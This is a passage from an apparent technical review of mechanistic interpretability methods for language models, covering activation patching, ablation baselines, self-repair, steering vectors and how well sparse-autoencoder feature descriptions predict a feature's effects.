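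Ahmad and colleagues describe this as 52.7% of the total effect, but they divide by the original margin. Replacing the whole statement would reverse the margin, from 7.78 to −7.78, which is twice the change from erasing it. The neuron therefore accounts for about 26% of the effect of whole-state patching, which is still a lot for one neuron. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret a reported share.

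Patching is most convincing when the task determines what should follow from the new value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each. One part of the state, a hidden bit, depended on the order of the moves. At the token that reported this bit, they shifted the activations within a 16-dimensional subspace by the average difference between activations for the bit's two values. The visible text stayed the same.

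They then looked at cases where the old and new bits should lead to different next states. The model continued from the edited bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. When they changed the upcoming move, the model's answer changed as the rules required, so the edit wasn't just pushing the model towards a fixed answer. However, the model was trained to write out its state, and few features in ordinary models have such exact rules to check against.

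### What to put in the feature's place

Ablation replaces an activation with another value, and a value of zero does not necessarily mean that the feature is absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point and lists mean ablation, resample ablation and optimal ablation, which uses the constant that damages the model's predictions least.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its mean across prompts and the current prompt's deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a feature's activation were 10 on every prompt, zero ablation could ruin the output, but mean ablation would change nothing. The damage from zero ablation would show that later layers rely on the constant value, and the lack of change under mean ablation would show that the feature doesn't carry differences between prompts.

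Zero ablation and mean ablation should therefore agree when the mean is close to zero, and they do. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much accuracy several models lost under each method. In five models with mean activations near zero, the losses correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The methods also agreed for five attention heads that matter for school mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing these heads lowered performance on the GSM8K benchmark by 40.6% and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

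Zero ablation and mean ablation gave opposite results in a small 2026 experiment on an SAE feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. The experimenter wanted to know which attention head drives this feature, so they measured the feature's activation rather than the model's answer. On 2,000 prompts that each contained a repetition, setting head 3's output to zero lowered the activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its mean over the same prompts raised the activation by 7%. The zero-ablation result alone would have supported the conclusion that head 3 drives the feature.

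The experimenter attributed the difference between the zero-ablation and mean-ablation results to the fact that a value of zero never occurs in training. That may be part of the reason, but the mean was taken over prompts that all contained repetitions, so it may have preserved some of the signal that ablation was meant to remove. Using a mean over ordinary text would separate these explanations, as would resample ablation, which the experiment did not include. The experiment covered one layer of one model, and for another feature and another head both methods produced a drop of about 30%.

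Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacement values on one scale. For a pair of prompts x and x′ and a replacement value v, they define the dose as:

λ = (f(x) + f(x′) − 2v) / (f(x′) − f(x))

A dose of +1 leaves the feature at its original value, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to its value on the other prompt. Suppose the activation is 2 on x, 5 on x′ and 3 on average.

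| Intervention on x | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | +2.33 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | +0.33 |
| Resample ablation (one draw) | 4 | −0.33 |
| Patching from x′ | 5 | −1 |
| Steering with α = 8 | 10 | −4.33 |

Zero ablation here moves the feature away from x′, which strengthens the contrast the experimenter wanted to remove. The dose also varies between pairs, and it can be very large when the two activations are similar, because the formula divides by their difference. Patching is better for testing whether a feature distinguishes two kinds of prompt, since it fixes the dose at −1 for every pair. When there is no natural partner prompt, resample ablation averaged over many draws at least keeps the feature within its usual range.

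### Self-repair

Even with a sensible replacement value, ablation can miss a feature that matters, because later layers may compensate, as they did in McGrath and colleagues' experiment. Researchers call this self-repair. The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

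The backups are as hard to detect as the name movers. Gong and colleagues prove that any score based on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure each component's ablation effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank components by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The method requires the researcher to know the name movers already.

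Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later components counteract a signal all the time, so ablating the signal also removes the response that counteracts it. The term "backup" suggests a part that switches on after a failure, but in their account nothing switches on. In a hypothetical case, a feature adds 3 to the log odds and a later neuron, reacting to the feature, subtracts 2. Ablating the feature removes both effects, so the log odds fall by only 1.

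To test this, they changed the true-or-false neurons by graded doses and measured how much each later component then contributed to the correct answer. If components switched on, the contribution should stay flat and then jump. They found roughly straight lines:

contribution = own part + γ × dose

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning their slope was negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

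The formula also explains how a component can look dormant. With an own part of 2 and a slope of −2, the contribution is 0 in the undisturbed model, where the dose is 1, and rises to 2 when the dose drops to 0. Gong and colleagues' dormant backups may therefore be counterweights whose two terms happen to cancel at a dose of 1. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position, and the lines bend once the dose goes far beyond −1, so the formula explains some self-repair well but may not explain all of it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) lends this explanation some support, reporting that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token even without ablation.

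If ablating a feature doesn't change the output, the output doesn't need that feature on the prompts tested. The feature may still have a role, because a backup or a strong counterweight can hide the effect of removing it. One way to tell these cases apart is to ablate the feature while holding later components at their original values. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their ranking had picked out, the margin dropped sharply. Patching and steering provide a further check, though later layers can partly cancel those changes too.

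### Strength and position

The effect of steering doesn't simply grow with its strength, α. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens and the steering vector is the difference between average states with and without the concept. As α increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a range where steering works and the text is still varied. At very large strengths, almost all the probability goes to a few tokens. They found the same patterns in experiments on eleven language models. The peak depends on the prompt, so a single value of α can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. Researchers therefore need to report results for a range of strengths.

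The usable range of steering strengths depends on where the vector is added. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 3 when adding the vector at every token, but up to 50 in a Gemma model and 80 in a Llama model when adding it only at the last token of the prompt. The token from which the vector is extracted also matters. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), 49.3% of 512 concepts could steer the model, and a better choice of token raised that share to 78.2%. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) found that steering SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic output, and in late layers it had little effect.

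Papers also measure steering strength in different units. Ronge and colleagues report that Anthropic clamped a transit infrastructure feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation. When asked how to get to a nearby shop, the model then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". Ronge and colleagues describe their own coefficient as a multiple of the SAE's normal output for the feature. Taken literally, this means a feature that is off stays off at any strength, because any multiple of zero is zero, whereas adding a fixed amount would turn it on.

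Steering involves so many choices that a failed attempt is only weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the state but not aligned with the output, and steering with them has no effect. One can anticipate this by multiplying the vector by the matrix that turns the final state into logits and checking which tokens score highest. This check covers only the direct path to the output, so it works less well for vectors that act through later layers.

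### The output measure

Log odds between two answers are useful because they can show small effects even when the printed answer stays the same. But they compare the probabilities of tokens, and a vector can make a token more likely regardless of the answer it stands for. If honest answers are labelled "A" more often than "B" in the examples used to build a vector, adding the vector may simply make "A" more likely.

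*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested steering under four ways of encoding the answers. The average effect, in units adjusted for random vectors, was 4.94 with the original encoding, 5.49 with direct answers, 4.71 with opaque ones and about 0 with the encoding reversed. An effect of zero would be expected if the vector pushed about equally towards the meaning and the old label, because reversing the labels would make the two pushes cancel. Someone who tested only the original encoding would have attributed the whole effect to the concept. Similarly, when Shih and colleagues changed which labels stood for which answers, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

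### Random directions of equal size

A large enough push in any direction changes the output, so an effect is informative only when compared with the effects of other directions. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, and one draw isn't enough. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* used five draws, kept each one fixed across prompts, and subtracted their effect. For ablation, the control has to move the state as far as ablating the feature does. If a feature has an activation of 20, the state's projection onto a random direction may be only 1, and ablating that direction would change the state far less.

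Random directions are also an easy control to beat, as Shih and colleagues showed with function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average outputs of attention heads that help with a task. They replaced the last token's state at one layer and all later ones with its value from a prompt that demonstrated the task correctly, and used the resulting gain in log odds as a reference value of 1.

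| Change at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Random vector of equal length | 0.175 | Between −0.316 and 0.085, along with the other controls |
| Other meaningful vectors of equal length | 0.612 to 0.665 | Same range |
| State from the correct prompt, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |

In Llama, only the correct function vector worked. In Qwen, the function vector clearly beat the random one, but vectors built in other ways, including one for a different task, did as well or better. With only random controls, the Qwen vector would have seemed specific to its task. The better control is therefore a meaningful vector of equal length that should not work.

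In the last row, steering succeeds but patching at the same place fails. These function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts, so they may create states that no prompt produces. The patch covered only the last token, so information about the task at earlier positions could still reach the output by another path. The patch's failure therefore does not rule out that the model represents the task.

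### Many vectors with one effect

The Qwen result raises a general problem. If several directions have the same effect, the effect cannot show which one the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a mathematical argument. For a small push, adding αv to the state changes the logits by roughly αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each entry of the state. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, which the output ignores. Adding one of them to a steering vector makes no difference:

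J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well. For example, if a state has two entries and the log odds depend only on the first, with J = (2, 0), then the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) both raise the log odds by 2 per unit of strength. But they are very different features, because projecting the state onto (1, 0) gives the first entry, while projecting it onto (1, 3) gives mostly the second. Different inputs would excite them, and most inputs that excite (1, 3) would do so through the second entry, which has no effect on the output.

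The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the null space of a real model is. J has tens of thousands of rows, one per token, and only a few thousand columns, so it isn't guaranteed to have a null space. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and to be undetectable on every prompt, a vector has to lie in the null space for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary across 200 prompts, but a direction in which activations don't vary could still affect later layers. Activations from 200 prompts can also vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most of a 4,096-dimensional space would show no variation whatever the model.

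Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. They steered two models towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector and had classifiers score the text. The scores differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they count as negligible. But when they added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and compared the logits, these vectors moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector did. The perpendicular vectors therefore changed the outputs considerably, but in ways that barely affected the classifiers' scores.

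They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet their scores differed little. This could mean either that both vectors steered well or that neither had much effect.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) provide firmer evidence in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt. The cosine similarity between vectors trained on the same examples ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. On average, all seven kinds still shifted the log odds in the intended direction by similar amounts.

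Although the null-space argument is unproven for real models, its practical conclusion holds up. Successful steering doesn't justify calling a vector "the honesty direction", because other vectors may have the same effect while responding to different inputs. The same problem applies to any direction or subspace chosen for its effect on the output, including the subspaces that DAS trains, some of which may be dormant. Measuring which inputs activate each candidate can help to choose between them.

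### Variation between prompts

Steering also works unevenly across prompts, which averages hide. Braun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. For about a third of the questions, the steering vector lowered the log odds of the intended answer instead of raising them. The share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst, which is what a vector with no consistent effect would produce. The measure counts tiny changes in the wrong direction as failures, so it may overstate the practical problem, but a causal claim about a typical prompt depends on this consistency.

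Much of the variation comes from the behaviour being steered. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the activations for the two answers to each training question. Steering was stronger and backfired less often when these differences pointed the same way. Braun and colleagues conclude that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single line.

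Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as the slope of the average log odds against α, and found that it had a correlation of 0.76 with a signal-to-noise ratio. They defined this ratio as the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio was high when the extracted vector lay close to that direction, which suggests that steering often fails because the vector is a poor estimate of the true direction.

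Dividing by the variance seems to matter. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours using the plain difference between average activations and found no meaningful relationship with steering quality, though it also scored written text instead of log odds. Bhattarai and Alhanai's result is a correlation based on averages over whole datasets, so a vector with a high ratio can still fail on particular prompts. Studies therefore need to report the spread of effects and the share of prompts where the effect went the wrong way.

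## Features whose exciting inputs do not predict their effect

The inputs that excite a feature suggest how it should affect the output. If a feature responds to pictures of beds, we would expect the network to need it to recognise bedrooms. Researchers first tested this on image classifiers, where two groups ran nearly the same experiment in 2018 and drew opposite conclusions.

### Selective units in image classifiers

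Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how strongly each unit in three image classifiers preferred a single class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes)

Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for a single class. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and a unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity barely predicted the rise, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units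 tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation. Morcos and colleagues warned that looking for a unit's optimal inputs may therefore be misleading, though they noted that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that ablating a unit reduces accuracy on particular classes. Zeroing a unit in their scene classifier that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, those two losses together lower the average by only about 0.1 points. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units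 in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

An average over all classes understates the effect of ablating the most selective units. A unit with a selectivity of 1 is already at zero on images outside its preferred class, so setting it to zero changes nothing for those images. The ablation can therefore affect at most a tenth of the images in a network with ten classes, and at most a thousandth in a network with a thousand.

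Zhou and colleagues' measure, the largest drop in any class, instead overstates a unit's effect, because among 365 classes some class will lose a few points even if the ablation only flips borderline images at random. But random flips would not explain why removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy most on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, or why removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points while removing random units made almost no difference.

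The measurements are compatible, since Zhou and colleagues also found that selective units matter no more than others for overall accuracy. They found too that selectivity predicts the largest drop in accuracy for a single class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, then changed selectivity by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised it. In one network they reduced selectivity 2.5-fold without losing accuracy, and in another, reducing it raised accuracy by about two points. So a network can do well without selective units, but this doesn't settle whether a network that already has them relies on them, which is what ablation tests.

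The bed unit's exciting inputs predicted which classes would lose accuracy, but not how much accuracy would fall on average. Measuring only overall accuracy would have made the unit look unimportant. Choosing which outcome to measure is harder in a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible next tokens instead of 365 classes.

### Reading and writing

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats an SAE feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder vector that reads from the state and a decoder vector that writes to it. Suppose a state has two entries, the encoder vector is (1, 0), and the decoder vector is (0, 1). On the state (3, 0), the feature activation is 3, and the feature adds (0, 3) to the state. Inputs that raise the first entry excite the feature, but steering with it changes only the second entry.

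Real SAEs cannot separate the two this completely. Their decoder vectors are trained to reconstruct the state, so each has to point towards something that is usually present when its feature fires. In the Gemma 2 SAEs that Liu and Deng studied, the encoder and decoder vectors align closely.

However, close alignment does not make a feature's effects predictable from its exciting inputs, because earlier layers determine which inputs move the state along a direction, while later layers determine what that movement does. For example, a feature that fires on "peanut" may be useful mainly because it helps the model predict "butter". The same problem arises for a plain direction, which uses one vector for both reading and writing.

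### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this distinction with two scores. They apply the logit lens, the direct-path check described earlier, to the decoder vector and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. Both scores start from this list.

The input score compares the list with the tokens that excite the feature. From each of up to 100 corpus examples, they take the token with the highest feature activation:

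input score = share of these top-activating tokens that are on the list

The output score comes from an intervention. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability is p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then:

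P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, a rank of 100 multiplies the probability by 0.9996, so in practice the output score is close to a plain change in probability.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B illustrate the scores. The experimenters steered the model with each while it continued the words "She saw a".

| | Layer 8 feature | Layer 22 feature |
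|---|---|---|
| Top tokens on the list | "primary" in various spellings | "hair" and "hairs" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Text under moderate steering | A teacher responsible for teaching her son | A girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess |
| Text under strong steering | "school" again and again, with some "primary school" | "hair" again and again |

Arad and colleagues call the first an input feature and the second an output feature. Steering with the "primary" feature still changed the text. At high strength, the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", and the likely next word was "school". Arad and colleagues count the moderately steered text as showing no effect, but the teacher in it may come from the same association. The output score does not capture this change because it counts only tokens on the list.

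An input score of 0 for the "hair" feature means only that the tokens that excite it are not words for hair. The feature presumably fires on words that often come just before "hair".

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and steering with those that did tended to produce words associated with the feature's top token. For example, steering with a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

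Part of this pattern may be particular to Gemma, which uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final states into logits, so the list for an early feature can contain the word that the feature recognises. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices. Liu and Deng compared its encoder vectors with the input matrix and its decoder vectors with the output matrix, and counted how often the top tokens formed a coherent group. For encoder vectors, the share was high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. For decoder vectors, it rose from almost nothing to over 50% at the last layer. Llama therefore also has recognition early and prediction late, but a list based on its output matrix would probably not show what the early features recognise, and their input scores would be low.

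### How much the output score improves steering

Arad and colleagues first tested steering by counting how many listed tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was 0.5 or 0.6 per text across all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for features with an output score above 0.9. This test is partly circular, since the same list is used to calculate the output score and to measure success.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept, and the benchmark combines them. The numbers below are for Gemma 2 9B.

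| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues reran them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered result with the originally reported one. Compared with their own rerun, the filter improved the rating by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered result also leaves out every concept whose feature fails the filter, whereas the results for other methods cover all the concepts. The output score does help to find features that steer well, but by less than the reported two- to threefold.

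### When activations are a good guide

Someone who wants to know which features matter for a particular answer might start with the most active ones. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared this choice with a ranking by estimated influence:

influence ≈ feature activation × gradient of the answer's score with respect to that activation

A feature can be very active yet have a gradient near zero, in which case small changes to it hardly affect the answer. One study zeroed selected features in layer 9 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly. Removing the 10 most active features left 91.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 51.2% after removing the 10 most influential. The influence ranking has an advantage because it uses the gradient of the same answer that the test scores. Even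 so, most of the highly active features were not needed for the answer.

Activations can predict effects much better than this when they come from a wider range of text. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They predicted a tag whenever a feature was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and kept the 50 feature-tag pairs that predicted best. Several of the resulting sets steered Gemma 2 9B about as well on AxBench as LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional weights. They also filtered features by output score, but removing this filter made only a modest difference.

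The selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even when Jørgensen and Hansen used the original Neuronpedia descriptions, so the new labels don't fully explain the result. However, Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, which the original benchmark did not do, and this helps their scores in a comparison with the benchmark's published ones.

This weakens the claim that exciting inputs have little predictive value for steering. A likely explanation is that the tags select for topics. A feature that stays active throughout posts about baseball is active both on baseball words and just before them, so what excites it is nearly the same as what it helps to predict. A feature for the word "primary" is different, because "primary" rarely follows itself. Measuring how much of a text keeps a feature active can distinguish these two kinds of feature,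 which a short list of top examples may not do.

### Descriptions drawn from outputs

Most published descriptions of SAE features come from exciting inputs alone. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared them with descriptions from two other sources. The first was the list of tokens obtained by applying the output matrix directly to the feature, which takes a single matrix multiplication. For the second, they amplified the feature on 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' logits changed most on average. In each case, a language model turned the data into a short description.

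They tested every description in two ways:

- For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should excite the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation.
- For outputs, they steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A language model then had to pick out which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

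The output test adjusted each feature's steering strength so that every feature changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount. The measure of change was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Without this adjustment, the judge might have picked whichever text was most distorted.

Across SAE features and neurons from several models, descriptions from exciting inputs did better on the input test and descriptions from outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two generally worked best on both tests. Descriptions from exciting inputs therefore miss part of what features do, and descriptions from outputs miss part of what triggers them.

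One feature fires on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it promotes words about war. A label based on only one of these observations would be misleading. Together, they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars.

Output descriptions also helped with features that seemed dead because no known input had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the descriptions to find text that activated some of these features. Starting input optimization from such text makes the search less likely to get stuck far from any exciting input.

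A poor description can make a perfectly good feature look as if it had no effect. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore score the match between a feature and its description in several ways. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the description excites the feature more than ordinary text does. It is 0 if the written text has the higher activation in half of all comparisons, and 1 if it always does. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature produces the described concept in the output:

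faithfulness = (best share of outputs with the concept − share when the feature is zeroed) / (1 − share when the feature is zeroed)

If 10% of outputs contain the concept with the feature at zero and 55% do at the best steering strength, faithfulness is 0.5. Negative values count as 0. In one of their examples, a feature for the phrase "under someone's belt" was described as "belt". Text about belts excited it poorly, so a low faithfulness score for "belt" would have been little evidence about the feature itself. High clarity with low faithfulness is more informative, because the description then fits the inputs but not the effect. The feature may still have an effect that the description misses. The business feature above could score this way under the description "business competition" while strongly promoting "war".

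### Effects that change with context

So far, each feature has had one effect to describe. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether this holds when the same feature is active in many different prompts. For each prompt, they ran the model from the SAE's reconstruction of the state, once with the feature and once without it, and subtracted the logits:

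effect on a prompt = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

The result is a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary. If a feature always does the same thing, the vectors from different prompts should point the same way. The main measure was the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors, which ignores how large each effect is. When the similarity was low, further tests checked for other patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but with opposite signs, or effects that vary within a few dimensions.

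Hoang and colleagues expected the answer to depend on what the feature does. They call a feature value-like if it carries a piece of information, such as the country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the prompt contains a string of random words and ends by repeating part of it. The model has to copy the word that followed that part the first time. A feature that helps with this should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another.

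To find pointer-like features, they kept SAE features of Gemma 2 2B that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task and in nearly all of its prompt variants. To find value-like features, they searched for a small set whose activations, when transferred from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris, would change the country in the answer but not the language or continent.

| | Pointer-like features | Value-like features with enough data |
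|---|---|---|
| Number, across three kinds of SAE | 239 | 10,632 |
| Effects point in one consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| Effects show some other low-dimensional pattern | 3 | About 2,000 |
| Effects are diffuse or fit no pattern | 233 | About 8,600 |

A single consistent direction was rare in both groups. Roughly a fifth of the value-like features showed low-dimensional patterns, a much larger share than in the other group, but these patterns usually involved several directions.

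The test is strict because it compares changes in all the logits at once. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of "France" by 3 on every prompt, while 250,000 other logits each shift by about 0.01, up or down at random on each prompt. The small shifts have a combined length of 5, so the cosine similarity between two prompts is about 9/34, or 0.26. The feature would look inconsistent, although its effect on the log odds of "France" over another country would be nearly the same every time. Hoang and colleagues' results show that a list of promoted tokens from one prompt, or an average over many, can be a poor summary of what a feature does on another prompt, but they don't rule out stable effects on a particular pair of answers. The study covers one layer of one small model and uses at most 64 prompts per feature.

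The pointer-like features mattered for the tasks. On a task where the prompt defines arbitrary labels for groups of words, removing nine of them from one SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Removing the pointer-like features lowered accuracy more than removing matched controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the drop was sometimes only a few points. The experimenters removed all the features in each set together, so the result doesn't show that every one was necessary.

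### Features that act through attention

These results bear on an objection to the output score, which counts only the tokens that a feature promotes most strongly along the direct path from its decoder vector to the logits. A feature might instead change which earlier words the model attends to, so that its effect on the output depends on those words. Its list of tokens would then be meaningless, and its output score would be close to zero.

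Liu and Deng looked for such features in the weights. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier position, and their dot product determines how much attention each earlier position receives. Multiplying a decoder vector by the next layer's query or key matrix gives the feature's contribution to either. If q is the contribution of feature i to the query, k is the contribution of feature j to the key, and each has n entries, then the pair adds roughly this much to the attention score:

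score(i, j) = (q · k) / √n

They then simulated how each feature, acting as a query, would divide its attention among all the features acting as keys. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys received more than 95% of its attention. They called a feature a key hub if its ten strongest queries gave it more than 25% of their attention on average. Every layer they studied had both query specialists and key hubs.

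To check these predictions, they ablated the features on prompts that strongly excited them and measured the attention patterns in the next layer. Each control was a feature active at the same position with a decoder vector of similar length. Across layers and models, the median effect of a query specialist was 43 to 2,161 times that of its control, and for key hubs it was 9 to 37 times. These features were selected for extreme weights and should do well in such a comparison, so the ratios don't describe typical features. But the ratios do confirm that some features strongly redirect attention.

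In the Gemma models, features without a coherent group of output tokens tended to have higher attention scores than features with one. The same tendency appeared in Llama's later layers, but the opposite appeared in its early layers. A filter based on output tokens would therefore tend to discard the features with the largest effects through attention. This may also explain why Arad and colleagues found low scores of both kinds in the middle layers, where Liu and Deng found the largest attention scores.

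Liu and Deng's attention experiment stopped at the next layer, so it did not show whether changing the attention pattern also changes the model's answer. Hoang and colleagues provide part of that evidence with their ablations. They found features with no stable output direction whose removal made the model fail at copying and looking things up, tasks that depend on finding the right earlier words. No single experiment has yet shown that the same features redirect attention and thereby change the answer, but the two results are consistent with that explanation.

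The objection is largely right, though it concerns the choice of tokens and prompt more than the intervention. Arad and colleagues run all the later layers after steering, so effects through attention reach the output they measure. But their prompt, "In my experience,", contains nothing for a feature to copy or look up, and the list of tokens that count is fixed in advance. A high output score is therefore good evidence that a feature promotes certain words, but we can't infer a feature's role from a low score.

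The output score can also be low because it measures probabilities. If a token has a probability of one in a million and steering raises its logit by 7, its probability rises to only about one in a thousand. This would barely raise the output score, even though it is a large change in log odds.

A better measure for a copying feature defines the correct answer by its place in the prompt. For each prompt, one can measure the log odds of the word that followed the earlier occurrence over some other word from the prompt. The tokens differ between prompts, but the measure keeps the same meaning, and a feature whose effect is spread across the vocabulary may still affect it consistently.

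### Diagnosing a weak or unexpected effect

Suppose a feature has clear exciting inputs, but intervening on it does little to the expected output. The following steps separate the possible explanations.

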